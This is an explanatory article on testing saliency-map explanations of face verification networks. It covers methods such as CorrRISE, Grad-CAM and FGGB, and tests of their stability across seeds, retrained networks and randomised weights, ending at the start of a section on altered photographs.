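# Testing saliency explanations of face verification systems: stability, agreement with human judgement, and limits as evidence

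## How face verification works and what a saliency map claims about it

Face verification software compares two photographs of faces to decide whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, and organisations use it to control access and check identities. A deep neural network makes the comparison, and people cannot interpret its intermediate calculations. A saliency map is one way to explain a single decision. It is an image-sized grid of numbers that assigns each pixel a score for its importance to the result, usually laid over the photograph as colours from blue (unimportant) to red (important).

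A saliency map can look convincing and still be wrong about the network, so researchers test these maps. They compute them a second time, alter the photographs slightly, cover the pixels that the maps mark, compare the marked areas with the ones people rely on, and give the maps to people who have a task to do. The conclusions these tests can support depend on what the system computes and on exactly what a map is meant to show about that computation.

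### From two photographs to a decision

The system starts with a probe (the image to be checked) and a stored reference image. In the pipeline that *Explainability Protocol and Methods* (Galdi, Mirabet Herranz and colleagues, 2023) uses as its standard, a face detector finds the face in each photograph, cuts it out and normalises the crop. Normalising includes alignment, in which the software rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth land in roughly the same places every time. The crops are small, often 112 by 112 pixels.

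A network then turns each crop into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, often 512. Training has pushed embeddings of the same person towards the same direction and those of different people apart. Galdi and colleagues point out that the individual numbers in an embedding have no clear relation to any place in the face image. A saliency map is supposed to restore that link.

The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings $F_A$ and $F_B$:

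$$s = \frac{F_A \cdot F_B}{\|F_A\|\,\|F_B\|}$$

The score $s$ can range from −1 to 1, and two identical images score 1. The system accepts the pair if $s$ exceeds a threshold $t$ and rejects it otherwise. The pair is either genuine (two images of the same person) or an impostor pair (images of two different people), so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Score above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
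|---|---|---|
| Genuine pair | True acceptance | False rejection |
| Impostor pair | False acceptance | True rejection |

The operator chooses the threshold, and raising it reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. For instance, *Explainable Face Recognition* (Williford, May and Byrne, 2020) sets the threshold so that the system accepts about one impostor pair in 10,000.

Most saliency methods come from object classification. A classifier scores one picture against a fixed list of classes, so a map can show which pixels raise the score for "dog". Face verification has no such list, and the people being verified were usually not in the training data. It also compares two images, so a pixel in the probe matters only in relation to the reference image, and the same probe may need a different map for each reference image. A classifier's answer is normally its highest-scoring class,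 but a verification decision also depends on a threshold, and an operator can reverse the decision on a pair by changing that threshold without altering the network or the photographs.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a pair of images scores 0.62, above the threshold of 0.40, so the system accepts it. A tester then covers one region of the probe at a time and recomputes the score.

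| Covered region | Score | Drop | Decision | Drop divided by the largest drop | Drop rescaled from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | | Accept | | |
| Eyes | 0.35 | 0.27 | Reject | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nose | 0.50 | 0.12 | Accept | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| Mouth | 0.58 | 0.04 | Accept | 0.15 | 0.00 |

A simple saliency map might colour the eyes red, the nose green and the mouth blue. In *On Black-Box Explanation for Face Verification*, Mery and Morris measure how the score changes when part of a face is removed. Two photographs of the gymnast Simone Biles scored 0.5699 with ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model. Removing one eye lowered the score to 0.4226, while removing one ear lowered it only to 0.5643. To get a full map, they move a soft-edged circular spot across the probe image in small steps and record the drop in score at each position.

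The last column uses Mery and Morris's rescaling, which sets the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. The mouth therefore gets a value of 0, even though covering it lowered the score by 0.04. A pair whose drops were ten times smaller (0.027, 0.012 and 0.004) would produce exactly the same picture, so the same deep red in two maps can represent effects of different sizes.

The map also explains the score rather than the decision, which depends on the threshold as well. The three drops in score are the same whatever the threshold, but their effect on the decision varies. At a threshold of 0.40, only the loss of the eyes leads to rejection. At 0.55, the loss of the nose would too, and at 0.30, no single region's loss would.

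The drops also don't show what happens when two regions disappear together. Covering the eyes and nose at once might lower the score by more or less than 0.39, depending on how far the rest of the face can make up for them. Mery and Morris address this in one variant by repeatedly removing the most important spot and searching what remains for the next one.

### How the main methods make a map

CorrRISE replaces the hand-picked regions with many random ones. *Towards Visual Saliency Explanations of Face Verification* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2023) introduced the method, and *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes a fuller version. In the fuller version, the program draws 1,000 masks, each with ten black squares of 30 by 30 pixels at random positions. Without overlaps, the ten squares would hide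 9,000 of the image's 12,544 pixels. (The 2023 version used 500 masks and filled the squares with random values between 0 and 1.) For each mask, the program covers image A, leaves image B whole, and records the score.

Every pixel of A now has two lists of 1,000 entries: whether it was visible under each mask (1 or 0), and what the score was. The value of the map at that pixel is the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

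$$S_A(i,j) = \mathrm{corr}_k\big(M_k(i,j),\, s_k\big)$$

Here $M_k(i,j)$ is the entry of mask $k$ at pixel $(i,j)$ and $s_k$ is the score under that mask. In the invented example, scores would tend to be high when the eyes are visible and low when they are hidden, so the eyes would get a strong positive correlation. Positive values make up the similarity map, and negative values, where the score tends to rise when the pixel is hidden, make up the dissimilarity map. The program then does the same with B masked and A whole. It never masks both images at once, because a system may match two different faces just because the same mask covers both.

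CorrRISE needs only the system's scores, so it can be used on commercial software. However, a correlation measures how consistently the score changes with a pixel's visibility, not how much it changes. An irrelevant pixel will also rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. With 1,000 independent masks, chance alone produces correlations of around 0.03 in either direction, and the method then labels the pixel "similar" or "dissimilar" according to the sign. Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, found that CorrRISE's dissimilarity maps often highlighted the background. They also object that the maps depend on random draws and on mask settings chosen by hand.

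Grad-CAM works from inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a coarse grid, 7 by 7 cells in the face networks that Zhang and Günther examined, with many channels of numbers in each cell. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output with respect to these numbers, that is, how much the output would change if each of them changed slightly. For faces, Lu and colleagues use the similarity score as the output. The method averages the gradient of each channel $c$ over all $K$ cells to get one weight per channel, and then adds up the channels in each cell $k$ with those weights:

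$$w_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{\partial s}{\partial a_c(k)}, \qquad M(k) = \sum_c w_c\, a_c(k)$$

Finally, it stretches the small grid to the size of the photograph. On a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, each cell becomes a block of 16 by 16.

Grad-CAM fits face networks badly, for two reasons given by Zhang and Günther. First, it gives each channel a single weight. This suits object classifiers, which usually average each channel over the whole picture before scoring it. Face networks keep the cells separate, so the same channel may raise the score at the eyebrow and lower it at the chin, and Grad-CAM's averaging cancels the two effects. Second, stretching the grid over the image is valid only if each cell depends on the pixels underneath it. Zhang and Günther traced which pixels affect which cell and found that this roughly holds in a shallower network, but that in deeper ones the cells at the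 top of the grid depended on the middle of the face. Their evidence is a set of example images processed with their own proposed method, so it shows that the displacement occurs but not how common it is. Where it occurs, a red forehead in a Grad-CAM map may reflect the influence of the nose.

Feature-guided gradient backpropagation, or FGGB, goes all the way back to the pixels. The obvious way to do that is to take the gradient of the score with respect to every pixel, but such gradients fluctuate sharply at small scales and can vanish on the way, which gives speckled maps. Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation*, therefore start from the embedding, one number at a time:

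1. For each of the $N$ numbers in the embedding of image A, compute its gradient with respect to the pixels, $G_k = \partial F_A^k / \partial I_A$. With 512 numbers this yields 512 gradient maps.
2. Take absolute values and divide each map by its overall size, so that a channel does not drop out merely because its gradients are small. The result is $\tilde G_k = |G_k| / \|G_k\|$.
3. Give each channel a weight equal to its own contribution to the cosine, $w_k = F_A^k F_B^k / (\|F_A\|\|F_B\|)$. These weights add up to the score $s$.
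4. Subtract an equal share of the threshold from each weight and add up the maps: $S_A = \sum_k \tilde G_k\,(w_k - t/N)$.
5. Put the positive pixels in the similarity map and the negative ones in the dissimilarity map.

After step 4 the weights add up to $s - t$, the margin by which the pair clears the threshold, which is 0.22 in the invented example. Moving the threshold therefore changes the FGGB map even though the score stays the same. Zhang and Günther wrote their own version of FGGB and set the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally frequent. Their dissimilarity maps for genuine pairs were largely empty, which they attribute to the method's sensitivity to the threshold. This is unsurprising, because the gradient maps contain no negative numbers and the weights for an accepted pair have a positive total, so few pixels can end up below zero. The absolute values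 in step 2 also discard whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the channel's value.

FGGB uses no random sampling and needs one backward pass per channel. Methods that cover parts of the face are slower. CorrRISE, at its 2024 settings, runs 2,000 masked images through the network for one pair. *Restricted Receptive Fields for Face Verification* (2025) reports that xFace, which covers the face more systematically, needs 2,260 passes through the network for a single map.

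### Two definitions of the task

Lu and colleagues define a saliency map as an explanation of the system's decision about a pair of images. If the system decides that the images show the same person, the map should show which regions the model treats as similar. If it decides that they show different people, the map should show which regions it treats as dissimilar. Each image gets its own map. The definition also covers the system's mistakes. In two cases where a model wrongly accepted a lookalike, CorrRISE highlighted the nose and mouth as similar, though more faintly than for the genuine pairs, and found no marked dissimilarity. In *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics*, Phillips and Przybocki (2020) require that when a system is wrong, the explanation describe how it arrived at the wrong answer.

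Calling regions "similar" overstates what the three methods measure, because none of them compares one nose with the other. CorrRISE detects that the score tends to be higher when the nose is visible, and it is an interpretation to say that the noses are alike. The label "dissimilar" is even less well supported. For genuine pairs, Lu and colleagues themselves report dissimilarity maps that concentrate on backgrounds and hats. Zhang and Günther doubt that the notion makes sense in every case, since it is hard to say which regions should differ most between two strangers.

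Williford and colleagues define the task by a triplet: a probe, another image of the same person (the mate) and an image of somebody else (the nonmate). The map should mark the regions of the probe that make it more similar to the mate and at the same time less similar to the nonmate. Their reason is that maps of pairs nearly always highlight the area around the eyes and the nose, which explains little about why the system preferred one person to another. In their mathematics the maps follow a triplet loss,

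$$L = \max\big(0,\ \|p-m\|^2 - \|p-n\|^2 + \alpha\big)$$

where $p$, $m$ and $n$ are the three embeddings and $\alpha$ is a safety margin. For embeddings of length 1 the squared distance equals $2 - 2s$, so what counts is the mate's lead over the nonmate in similarity score.

In the invented example, the definitions can disagree about which region matters most. The same probe scores 0.45 against a lookalike, which is above the threshold of 0.40 and therefore a false acceptance. That score falls to 0.20 with the eyes covered, 0.43 with the nose covered and 0.42 with the mouth covered. The mate's score is originally 0.17 higher than the lookalike's, and this gap shrinks to 0.15 without the eyes, 0.07 without the nose and 0.16 without the mouth. The eyes therefore dominate the saliency map of either pair, even though the nose contributes most to distinguishing the two people.

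Lu and colleagues object that the triplet definition is impractical because a verification system compares one pair at a time and is never given a triplet. This is true of systems that unlock a phone or a door. But an examiner who receives a ranked list of candidates and wants to know why one ranks above the next is asking for a comparison with a nonmate. Triplets are also useful for testing, because Williford and colleagues can create the nonmate by altering a single region and therefore know where the difference lies. This is the basis of their "inpainting game".

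### Five things a good map might be

Under either definition, people use the same words to praise maps for different qualities. Mery and Morris conclude that one of their methods gives maps that are "stable and interpretable to humans" after seeing that the centre of the face stayed marked across photographs of varying quality, pose and occlusion. This is separate from their criticism of two rival methods, whose results vary slightly with every run on the same photograph. Consistency across different photographs also does not show whether the marked areas drive the score.

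Faithfulness is how far a saliency map reflects what changes the model's output. A faithful map can still be unstable, at odds with human judgement, and of no practical use. For example, a network might match photographs by their backgrounds, so that covering the left border lowers the score exactly as much as covering the right. A method that marks one of the two borders at random would always mark a region that affects the score. But the mark would switch sides between runs and when the photograph is brightened, nobody would expect it there, and a clerk comparing the two faces could not use it.

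Run-to-run stability is how similar the maps are when the same method is run again on the same image pair and model. A program that turned the image file's checksum into coloured blotches would be perfectly stable in this sense, even though changing one pixel would move the blotches and they would have nothing to do with the network or with faces.

Perturbation stability is a separate measure of how similar the maps stay when a photograph changes slightly and the decision stays the same. Suppose a program ignores the photograph and marks a patch whose position depends only on a random seed, the number that starts its random draws. The patch stays in place when the photograph changes if the tester keeps the same seed, but moves if the seed changes. When a tester uses a method like CorrRISE to compare an original with its altered copy, drawing new random masks would therefore mix instability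 caused by the masks with instability caused by the alteration.

Human agreement, which many papers call plausibility, is how far a map marks the areas that people name, look at or rely on. These three can differ because people are poor judges of which facial features they use, a finding that Phillips and Przybocki cite from earlier research. A program that picks one area at random from those people name in a survey, such as the eyes on one run and the mouth on the next, will always match some people's answers. It fails on every other measure, and its maps are false if the network relies on the background. Lu and colleagues warn of a more realistic case, a method that colours the centre of every face without any connection to the model. Its maps would look excellent because alignment puts the nose in the centre of every crop.

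Usefulness means that seeing the map makes a person better at a stated task. A map can be useful without having any of the other properties. Suppose a system makes most of its errors on blurred photographs, and blurred photographs happen to produce scattered maps. A reviewer who learns to double-check the system's decision whenever the map is scattered will catch more errors. This is true even if the highlighted pixels don't matter to the decision, differ on each run and after each small change, and look nothing like what a person would focus on.

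The task has to be named because people want these maps for different purposes. Developers hope to debug a model and find out whether it is biased. Forensic examiners compare the shape of facial features, scars and blemishes according to written standards, and want to know whether the matcher that produced their candidate list used similar features. In court, they may have to explain what the algorithm contributed. Phillips and Przybocki add the police officer who needs very little detail, the jury that needs an explanation in lay terms, and the convict preparing an appeal who wants every detail. A map of pixels may be the wrong kind of explanation for someone the system has just refused. Galdi and colleagues note that such a person can't learn from it whether better light or another angle would help, which is one reason they work on explanations in terms of named regions of the face.

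## Running the explanation again: new random seeds, retrained networks and randomised networks

The simplest test of a saliency map is to compute it again and compare the two results. A tester can change one of three things before the second run. A new random seed changes only the method's own random draws, so the map should stay the same. If the tester replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, the network can no longer recognise anybody, and a map that explained its decisions should lose its structure. The tester can also train a second network in the same way, from a different random start, until it is equally accurate. Its map for the same pair of faces may look different, and whether that counts against the method is disputed and not obvious.

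### Measuring how alike two maps are

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, give formulas for three common measures. Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares two maps $A$ and $B$ window by window, here in windows of 11 by 11 pixels, after rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_A\mu_B + c_1)(2\sigma_{AB} + c_2)}{(\mu_A^2+\mu_B^2+c_1)(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+c_2)}$$

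Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of each map inside the window, and $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance. The constants $c_1 = 0.01^2$ and $c_2 = 0.03^2$ prevent division by zero. Identical maps score 1. Two equally blank windows also score 1, so a pair of maps with large empty backgrounds gets a high average score even if the coloured parts differ.

Spearman rank correlation ignores how large the values are and looks only at their order. If $r_j$ is the rank of pixel $j$ in one map and $q_j$ its rank in the other, then

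$$\rho = \frac{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)(q_j-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2\,\sum_j (q_j-\bar q)^2}}$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for unrelated maps. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale it to $(\rho+1)/2$, which gives unrelated maps 0.5. The correlation weights every pixel equally, so the order of thousands of unimportant pixels can outweigh that of the few that a viewer notices.

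The overlap of the top $k$ pixels, also known as the Jaccard index, looks at nothing but those few:

$$J_k = \frac{|T_A \cap T_B|}{|T_A \cup T_B|}$$

where $T_A$ and $T_B$ are the sets of the $k$ highest pixels. If two top-100 sets share 60 pixels, together they contain 140 different ones, and the overlap is 60/140, or 0.43. On a face crop of 112 by 112 pixels, two random sets of 100 would share fewer than one pixel on average. The measure is harsh on small displacements. If the top 100 pixels form a square of 10 by 10 and the square moves sideways by five pixels, the overlap drops to 0.33, although a viewer would hardly notice.

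These measures can disagree badly. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) compares maps from VGG16, an image classifier, before and after random numbers replace the weights of its last three feed-forward layers. For the SplitLRP method, the Spearman correlation was about 1.00, but SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56. A tester who reported only the Spearman correlation would conclude that the randomisation had not changed the maps.

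A measure also needs a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared real maps of 50 images with random noise and got values within 0.005 of zero on every measure they used. That baseline holds for noise that differs from pixel to pixel, but it is far too strict for smooth maps, including those CorrRISE produces.

### A confidence interval over repeated runs

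With more than two runs, a tester can look at each pixel's spread. Gawantka, Just and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Evaluating the Stability of XAI Explanations*, propose this for tables of job applicants, where each feature, such as years in a job, gets an importance value. They run the method $c$ times on the same case with the same model, take the mean $\mu_i$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of feature $i$ over the runs, and compute a 95 per cent confidence interval:

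$$\mathrm{CI}_i = \mu_i \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{c}}$$

They then average over all features to get one number for the method. They call this property reliability, which is what run-to-run stability means here.

The interval describes how precisely the tester knows the average map, not how much single maps vary around it. If one pixel's value has a standard deviation of 0.045 between runs, the interval is ±0.009 after 100 runs and ±0.0009 after 10,000, but the pixel's value in a new map still differs from the average by up to 0.09 in 95 per cent of cases. A tester can therefore make any method look reliable by running it more often. Gawantka and colleagues suggest measuring how fast the interval shrinks, but for independent runs it shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{c}$ whatever the method. The standard deviation $\sigma_i$ does distinguish methods. For images, it is better shown as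 a second map than averaged over all pixels, because a stable background can lower the average and hide large variation in an area such as the cheek.

### Sampling noise in CorrRISE

CorrRISE correlates each pixel's visibility with the score. The network always gives the same masked photograph the same score, so all the noise comes from the choice of masks. For example, if only the eyes affect the score, the left side of the forehead will still correlate with it somewhat in a draw of 500 masks where it happens to be visible slightly more often when the eyes are, and in the next draw this may happen to the chin instead.

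For a pixel with no real influence, the standard error of a correlation over $N$ masks is about $1/\sqrt{N}$:

| Masks | Standard error | Range of 95% of chance correlations |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.045 | −0.088 to 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | −0.062 to 0.062 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | −0.044 to 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | −0.020 to 0.020 |

Halving the noise takes four times as many masks. Lu and colleagues report neither an estimate of this noise nor results from repeated runs for their 500-mask version.

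CorrRISE's noise is smooth, because two neighbouring pixels nearly always lie under the same squares. For black squares of 30 by 30 pixels, ten to a mask and all wholly inside the image, the visibility of two adjacent pixels near the centre has a correlation of about 0.93. The correlation falls to 0.28 at a distance of 15 pixels and to slightly below zero at 30. The chance errors of two pixels are correlated to the same degree, so they form soft blobs about the size of a mask square. On a face crop, that is also about the size of a mouth, or of an eye with its eyebrow. Noise that varied independently from pixel to pixel would be easier for viewers to discount, because it would look like static.

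Such blobs are common. The crop has room for about 14 squares side by side, and if each were an independent draw, the chance that at least one exceeds two standard errors would be roughly a half. How visible a blob is depends on the rest of the map. It is a faint tint beside a real correlation of 0.5, but in a map whose highest value is 0.1, rescaling the colours turns it deep red. Lu and colleagues report that the similarity maps of non-matching faces have rather low values, so a reader should suspect noise in these maps first.

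The same reasoning predicts how well two runs will agree. If the true correlations vary over the face with a standard deviation of $\tau$, the expected correlation between maps from two independent sets of masks is about

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + 1/N}$$

For a strong map with $\tau = 0.10$, the expected correlation between two runs is 0.83 with 500 masks and 0.95 with 2,000. For a weak map with $\tau = 0.03$, it is 0.31 and 0.64. A single stability figure for CorrRISE would therefore mean little unless the strength of the maps and the number of masks were reported with it. Two maps of pure noise can also agree quite well by chance, because smooth noise contains so few independent areas. Their correlation has a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.2, against less than 0.01 for pixel-by-pixel noise on the same crop, so a correlation of 0.3 between two runs is weak evidence that they share anything.

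Using more masks does not fix every problem. Each mask has ten squares, so when more of them land on the background, fewer cover the face. Scores therefore tend to be slightly higher when the background is hidden, which gives background pixels a slightly negative correlation and puts them in the dissimilarity map. This effect comes from the design of the masks, so it would appear on every run. It may partly explain why Zhang and Günther found so much background in CorrRISE's dissimilarity maps.

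### LIME, KernelSHAP and the deterministic methods

LIME, one of the most widely used explanation methods, has the same weakness in another form. For images, it first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour, perhaps 100 of them. It hides random combinations of superpixels, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. Gawantka and colleagues write this as

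$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g}\; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $g$ is the simple one. $L$ measures how much their outputs differ on altered copies close to the original $x$, where $\pi_x$ defines "close", and $\Omega$ penalises complexity in $g$. When $g$ is linear, its coefficients form the saliency map. For face verification, $f$ would be the similarity score between $x$ and a second photograph, which is held fixed.

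A rough calculation shows how large the noise can get. If a pair has a score of 0.62 and 100 superpixels account for all of it, the average superpixel contributes about 0.006. If LIME hides each superpixel half the time, draws 1,000 combinations, and fits a linear model that misses the true score by 0.05 on average, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.003, ignoring the weighting for closeness. That is half the average superpixel's contribution. Because LIME colours each superpixel uniformly, the error fills a whole patch with a natural-looking outline.

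Gawantka and colleagues report that, in their earlier experiments, LIME still gave inconsistent explanations after 10, 100 and 1,000 repetitions on the same case. This is expected, because repeating a run does not change the number of samples within it. *A Faithful and Stable Explanation Method for Image Classification* (2025) traces LIME's problems to both the random perturbation and the superpixels. It proposes a method that hides semantic concepts instead of superpixels and selects samples closer to the original, and reports better stability than LIME on several datasets.

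KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. A region's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all possible combinations of the other regions. Ten regions have 1,024 combinations, so a program can try them all and get the same answer every time. A hundred superpixels have about $10^{30}$, so KernelSHAP has to use a random sample of them. Gawantka and colleagues therefore class it as non-deterministic, along with LIME and a third method, CIU. CIU did best in their repeated runs, but it also samples at random.

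| Method | What changes with the seed |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM, FGGB | Nothing |
| Integrated gradients with a fixed baseline | Nothing |
| Moving a spot over the face in fixed steps | Nothing |
| SmoothGrad | The noise in the copies of the photograph whose gradients it averages |
| RISE, CorrRISE | The positions of the masks |
| LIME | The combinations of superpixels that it hides |
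| KernelSHAP | The combinations of regions that it tries, unless it tries them all |

The methods marked "Nothing" score 1 on every measure when a tester reruns them, apart from rounding differences on parallel hardware. This is convenient but isn't evidence of quality, since Grad-CAM repeats exactly even where its grid has shifted away from the pixels underneath. Fixing the seed makes CorrRISE and LIME repeat exactly too, but the chance blobs then appear in the same place every time, so rerunning the method can't expose them. Testing run-to-run stability therefore requires deliberately changing the seed.

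### Replacing the trained weights with random numbers

Adebayo and colleagues introduced the randomisation test in 2018, when researchers developing new methods were often guided by how appealing the maps looked. They replaced the weights in the last layers of Inception v3, an object classifier, with random numbers and recomputed the map. They then repeated this block by block towards the input until, after 17 steps, no trained weights remained. In another version, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others intact. They also trained smaller networks on images with shuffled labels to more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training set. These networks had memorised the labels and did no better than guessing on new images, so a method that explains what a network has learned should give them different maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

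The plain gradient changed a great deal, but guided backpropagation, which computes a gradient while discarding negative values on the way back through the network, barely changed. On one skeletal X-ray, its maps for a trained network and for a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Adebayo and colleagues found a striking resemblance between such maps and the output of an edge detector, a classical program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without a trained network. People see the object's outline in such a map and mistake it for an explanation.

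Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised, and the Spearman correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but the correlation of the signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the randomisation began. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value, so the photograph's outline remains visible even when the gradients are random. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found correlations near zero for integrated gradients from the last layer onwards. The sign matters even more in face verification because it decides whether a pixel goes into the similarity map or the dissimilarity map, so a tester who compared only absolute values would not detect a complete swap of the two maps.

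Adebayo and colleagues concluded that Grad-CAM passed their randomisation test, though by SSIM its maps stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation did. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which tabulates the published evidence for each method, lists the Grad-CAM family as partial or dependent on the variant. It leaves the entries for LIME, KernelSHAP and RISE blank, making no claim either way, so it has no RISE result that could be applied to CorrRISE, which is derived from RISE.

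Lu and colleagues therefore ran their own version, applying CorrRISE to a ResNet-50, the 50-layer network they used for face recognition, with random initial weights. The maps were nonsense, while those of the normal network looked meaningful. Lu and colleagues take this as proof that the method relies on a working recognition model, and it does answer their worry about methods that simply colour the centre of every face. But they compared the maps by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned about, and report no similarity figure. The colours also need careful interpretation because Pearson's formula divides by the spread of the scores. Even a random network whose score changes only in the fourth decimal place produces a complete set of correlations, so the trained network is distinguished by where its map is strong.

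### Objections to the randomisation test

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) starts from a conflict between two tests of saliency methods. Guided backpropagation does badly on the randomisation test, as do some forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network in shares. But these methods clearly outperformed the plain gradient and integrated gradients when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest and measured the effect on the output. If the randomisation test measured quality, the blurring test should have ranked the methods in closer to the reverse order.

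Gradients in deep networks behave much like noise, and Binder and colleagues argue that this explains some of the good scores for gradient maps. The second factor in the SSIM formula depends on the covariance between the two maps. A map of fresh random noise has an expected covariance of zero with any other map, so its SSIM is close to the lowest possible value, which counts as the best result in this test.

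The fewer masks CorrRISE uses, the better it will do on the randomisation test. With 50 masks, the maps of the trained and the randomised network would differ greatly even if the method ignored the network's weights, because each run would use different masks. A tester can guard against this by measuring the similarity between two maps of the trained network made with different seeds. The similarity between the trained and randomised networks' maps then has to fall well below that figure, not just below 1.

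Binder and colleagues also doubt that the map ought to change completely. Many networks, including the ResNet family, have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unaltered. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the network's scores for its 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original ones. Because the network still behaves much as it did, a faithful map of it should also look similar.

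Intact lower layers have a similar effect. If they do not respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer, trained or random, can use it, and the lake should stay unmarked. Strong responses also tend to remain prominent in the explanation after later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of inputs to a random neuron is at least $K$ times as active as another, the weaker group is unlikely to contribute more. For two groups of equal size and $K = 5$, their formula gives a probability of about 6 per cent that it does. The arguments about lower layers apply to a network that is only partly random, so they are much weaker objections to the test by Lu and colleagues, who randomised the whole backbone.

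The choice of images can also decide whether a method passes the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used tasks with several objects in each picture, only one of which determined the label. On these tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed, because their maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. Face crops, by contrast, each contain a single face in a standard position. A trained and a random network may both respond to the strong contrasts around the eyes, so similar maps would not prove that the method had ignored the weights.

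Binder and colleagues accept the original premise that changing a model's parameters and behaviour should change its explanation. They recommend the test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights have any effect on the map, but reject it as a way of ranking methods that pass. CorrRISE passes this check, because the weights do affect its map.

### Training a second network

Two training runs with the same data and procedure end with different weights, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. Suppose both networks accept a pair of photographs with the same score, but the saliency map marks the eyebrows for one network and the mouth for the other. If the networks really rely on different features, the maps should differ. But someone who asks why the photographs match usually wants an answer about faces, or about the product they are using. An answer that would change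 if the network were retrained with a different seed is a poor one for that purpose, even if it is true of the network tested.

Studies in other fields have found that explanations vary between retrainings. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar cite work on medical images in which gradient-based maps differed substantially. Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, study language models whose explanations give each word a relevance score, and these scores also depend on the randomness of training. They find that the signal-to-noise ratio poorly reflects relative differences in relevance between words. They prefer to correlate each explanation with the mean explanation, which captures relative differences better but loses absolute ones. For a face pair, a tester could train ten networks, correlate the average map of nine with the map of the tenth, and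 repeat this with each network held out in turn.

For face verification, the closest thing to a retraining test is Lu and colleagues' comparison of ArcFace, MagFace and AdaFace, three ways of training a face recognition network. All three networks used the same ResNet-50 design and training images, and were between 99.5 and 99.9 per cent accurate on a standard test set. CorrRISE's deletion scores, which summarise how fast accuracy falls as the marked pixels are removed, were 23.29, 23.35 and 23.31. Lu and colleagues conclude that CorrRISE works for any model. However, the scores are averages over a whole dataset, and could be this close even if the three networks' maps for each pair of images disagreed.

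Before attributing a difference between two maps to the networks, the tester has to account for the method's own noise. Two CorrRISE maps of the same network, each made with 500 masks, will differ by about 0.06 at a typical pixel through sampling alone. If the maps from two networks differ by more than that, the tester can cover the eyebrows and then the mouth, and measure how much each network's score drops. If the first network's score drops more with the eyebrows covered and the second's drops more with the mouth covered, the maps differ because the networks rely on different parts of the face.

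### A fixed spot in the centre of the face

A program that drew the same soft red spot in the centre of every crop, regardless of the photographs or the network, would appear perfectly stable. Its SSIM, Spearman correlation and top-100 overlap between runs would all be exactly 1, the highest possible value, and its confidence interval would have zero width. The spot would also stay the same after the network was retrained, which some would count in the program's favour. Only the test with a randomised network would reveal the flaw, because the spot would stay in place when a real explanation should change.

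Two other invented programs show what the tests miss when a tester uses them separately and together:

| Program | New seed | Retrained network | Randomised network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spot in the centre | Same map: passes | Same map | Same map: fails |
| Fresh noise on every run | Different map: fails | Different map | Different map: passes |
| Blotches placed by a checksum of the network's weights | Same map: passes | Different map | Different map: passes |

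The checksum program passes both of the undisputed tests even though it explains nothing. On retrained networks, it even looks like a sensitive method that has detected real differences between them. Passing both tests therefore rules out that a map is due to chance or unconnected to the network, but it doesn't show whether the marked pixels affect the score.

The spot is also a useful baseline for real methods, since many of their maps concentrate on the middle of the face. Lu and colleagues note that CorrRISE's maps vary from person to person, with more weight on the cheek in one pair and on the open mouth in another. A fixed spot could not produce such differences, but they could come from sampling noise. To check whether noise explains the differences, a tester can compute each pair's map twice with different seeds, then see whether the two runs correlate more strongly than maps of different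 pairs do. If both correlations are 0.8, the maps show nothing particular to the pair, and a spot in the shape of the average map would serve as well.

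## Explaining slightly altered photographs

A verification system rarely receives the same portrait twice in the same form. A website may recompress the file, the face detector may place its crop two pixels further left, or the lighting may change. The system usually still reaches the same decision about whether two faces match. If the saliency map nevertheless moves from the eyes to the chin, it is a poor guide to what the faces have in common. Stability under such changes, or perturbation stability, is harder to test than run-to-run stability because the tester has to decide which changes to a photograph should not affect the map.

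### The local Lipschitz constant and max-sensitivity

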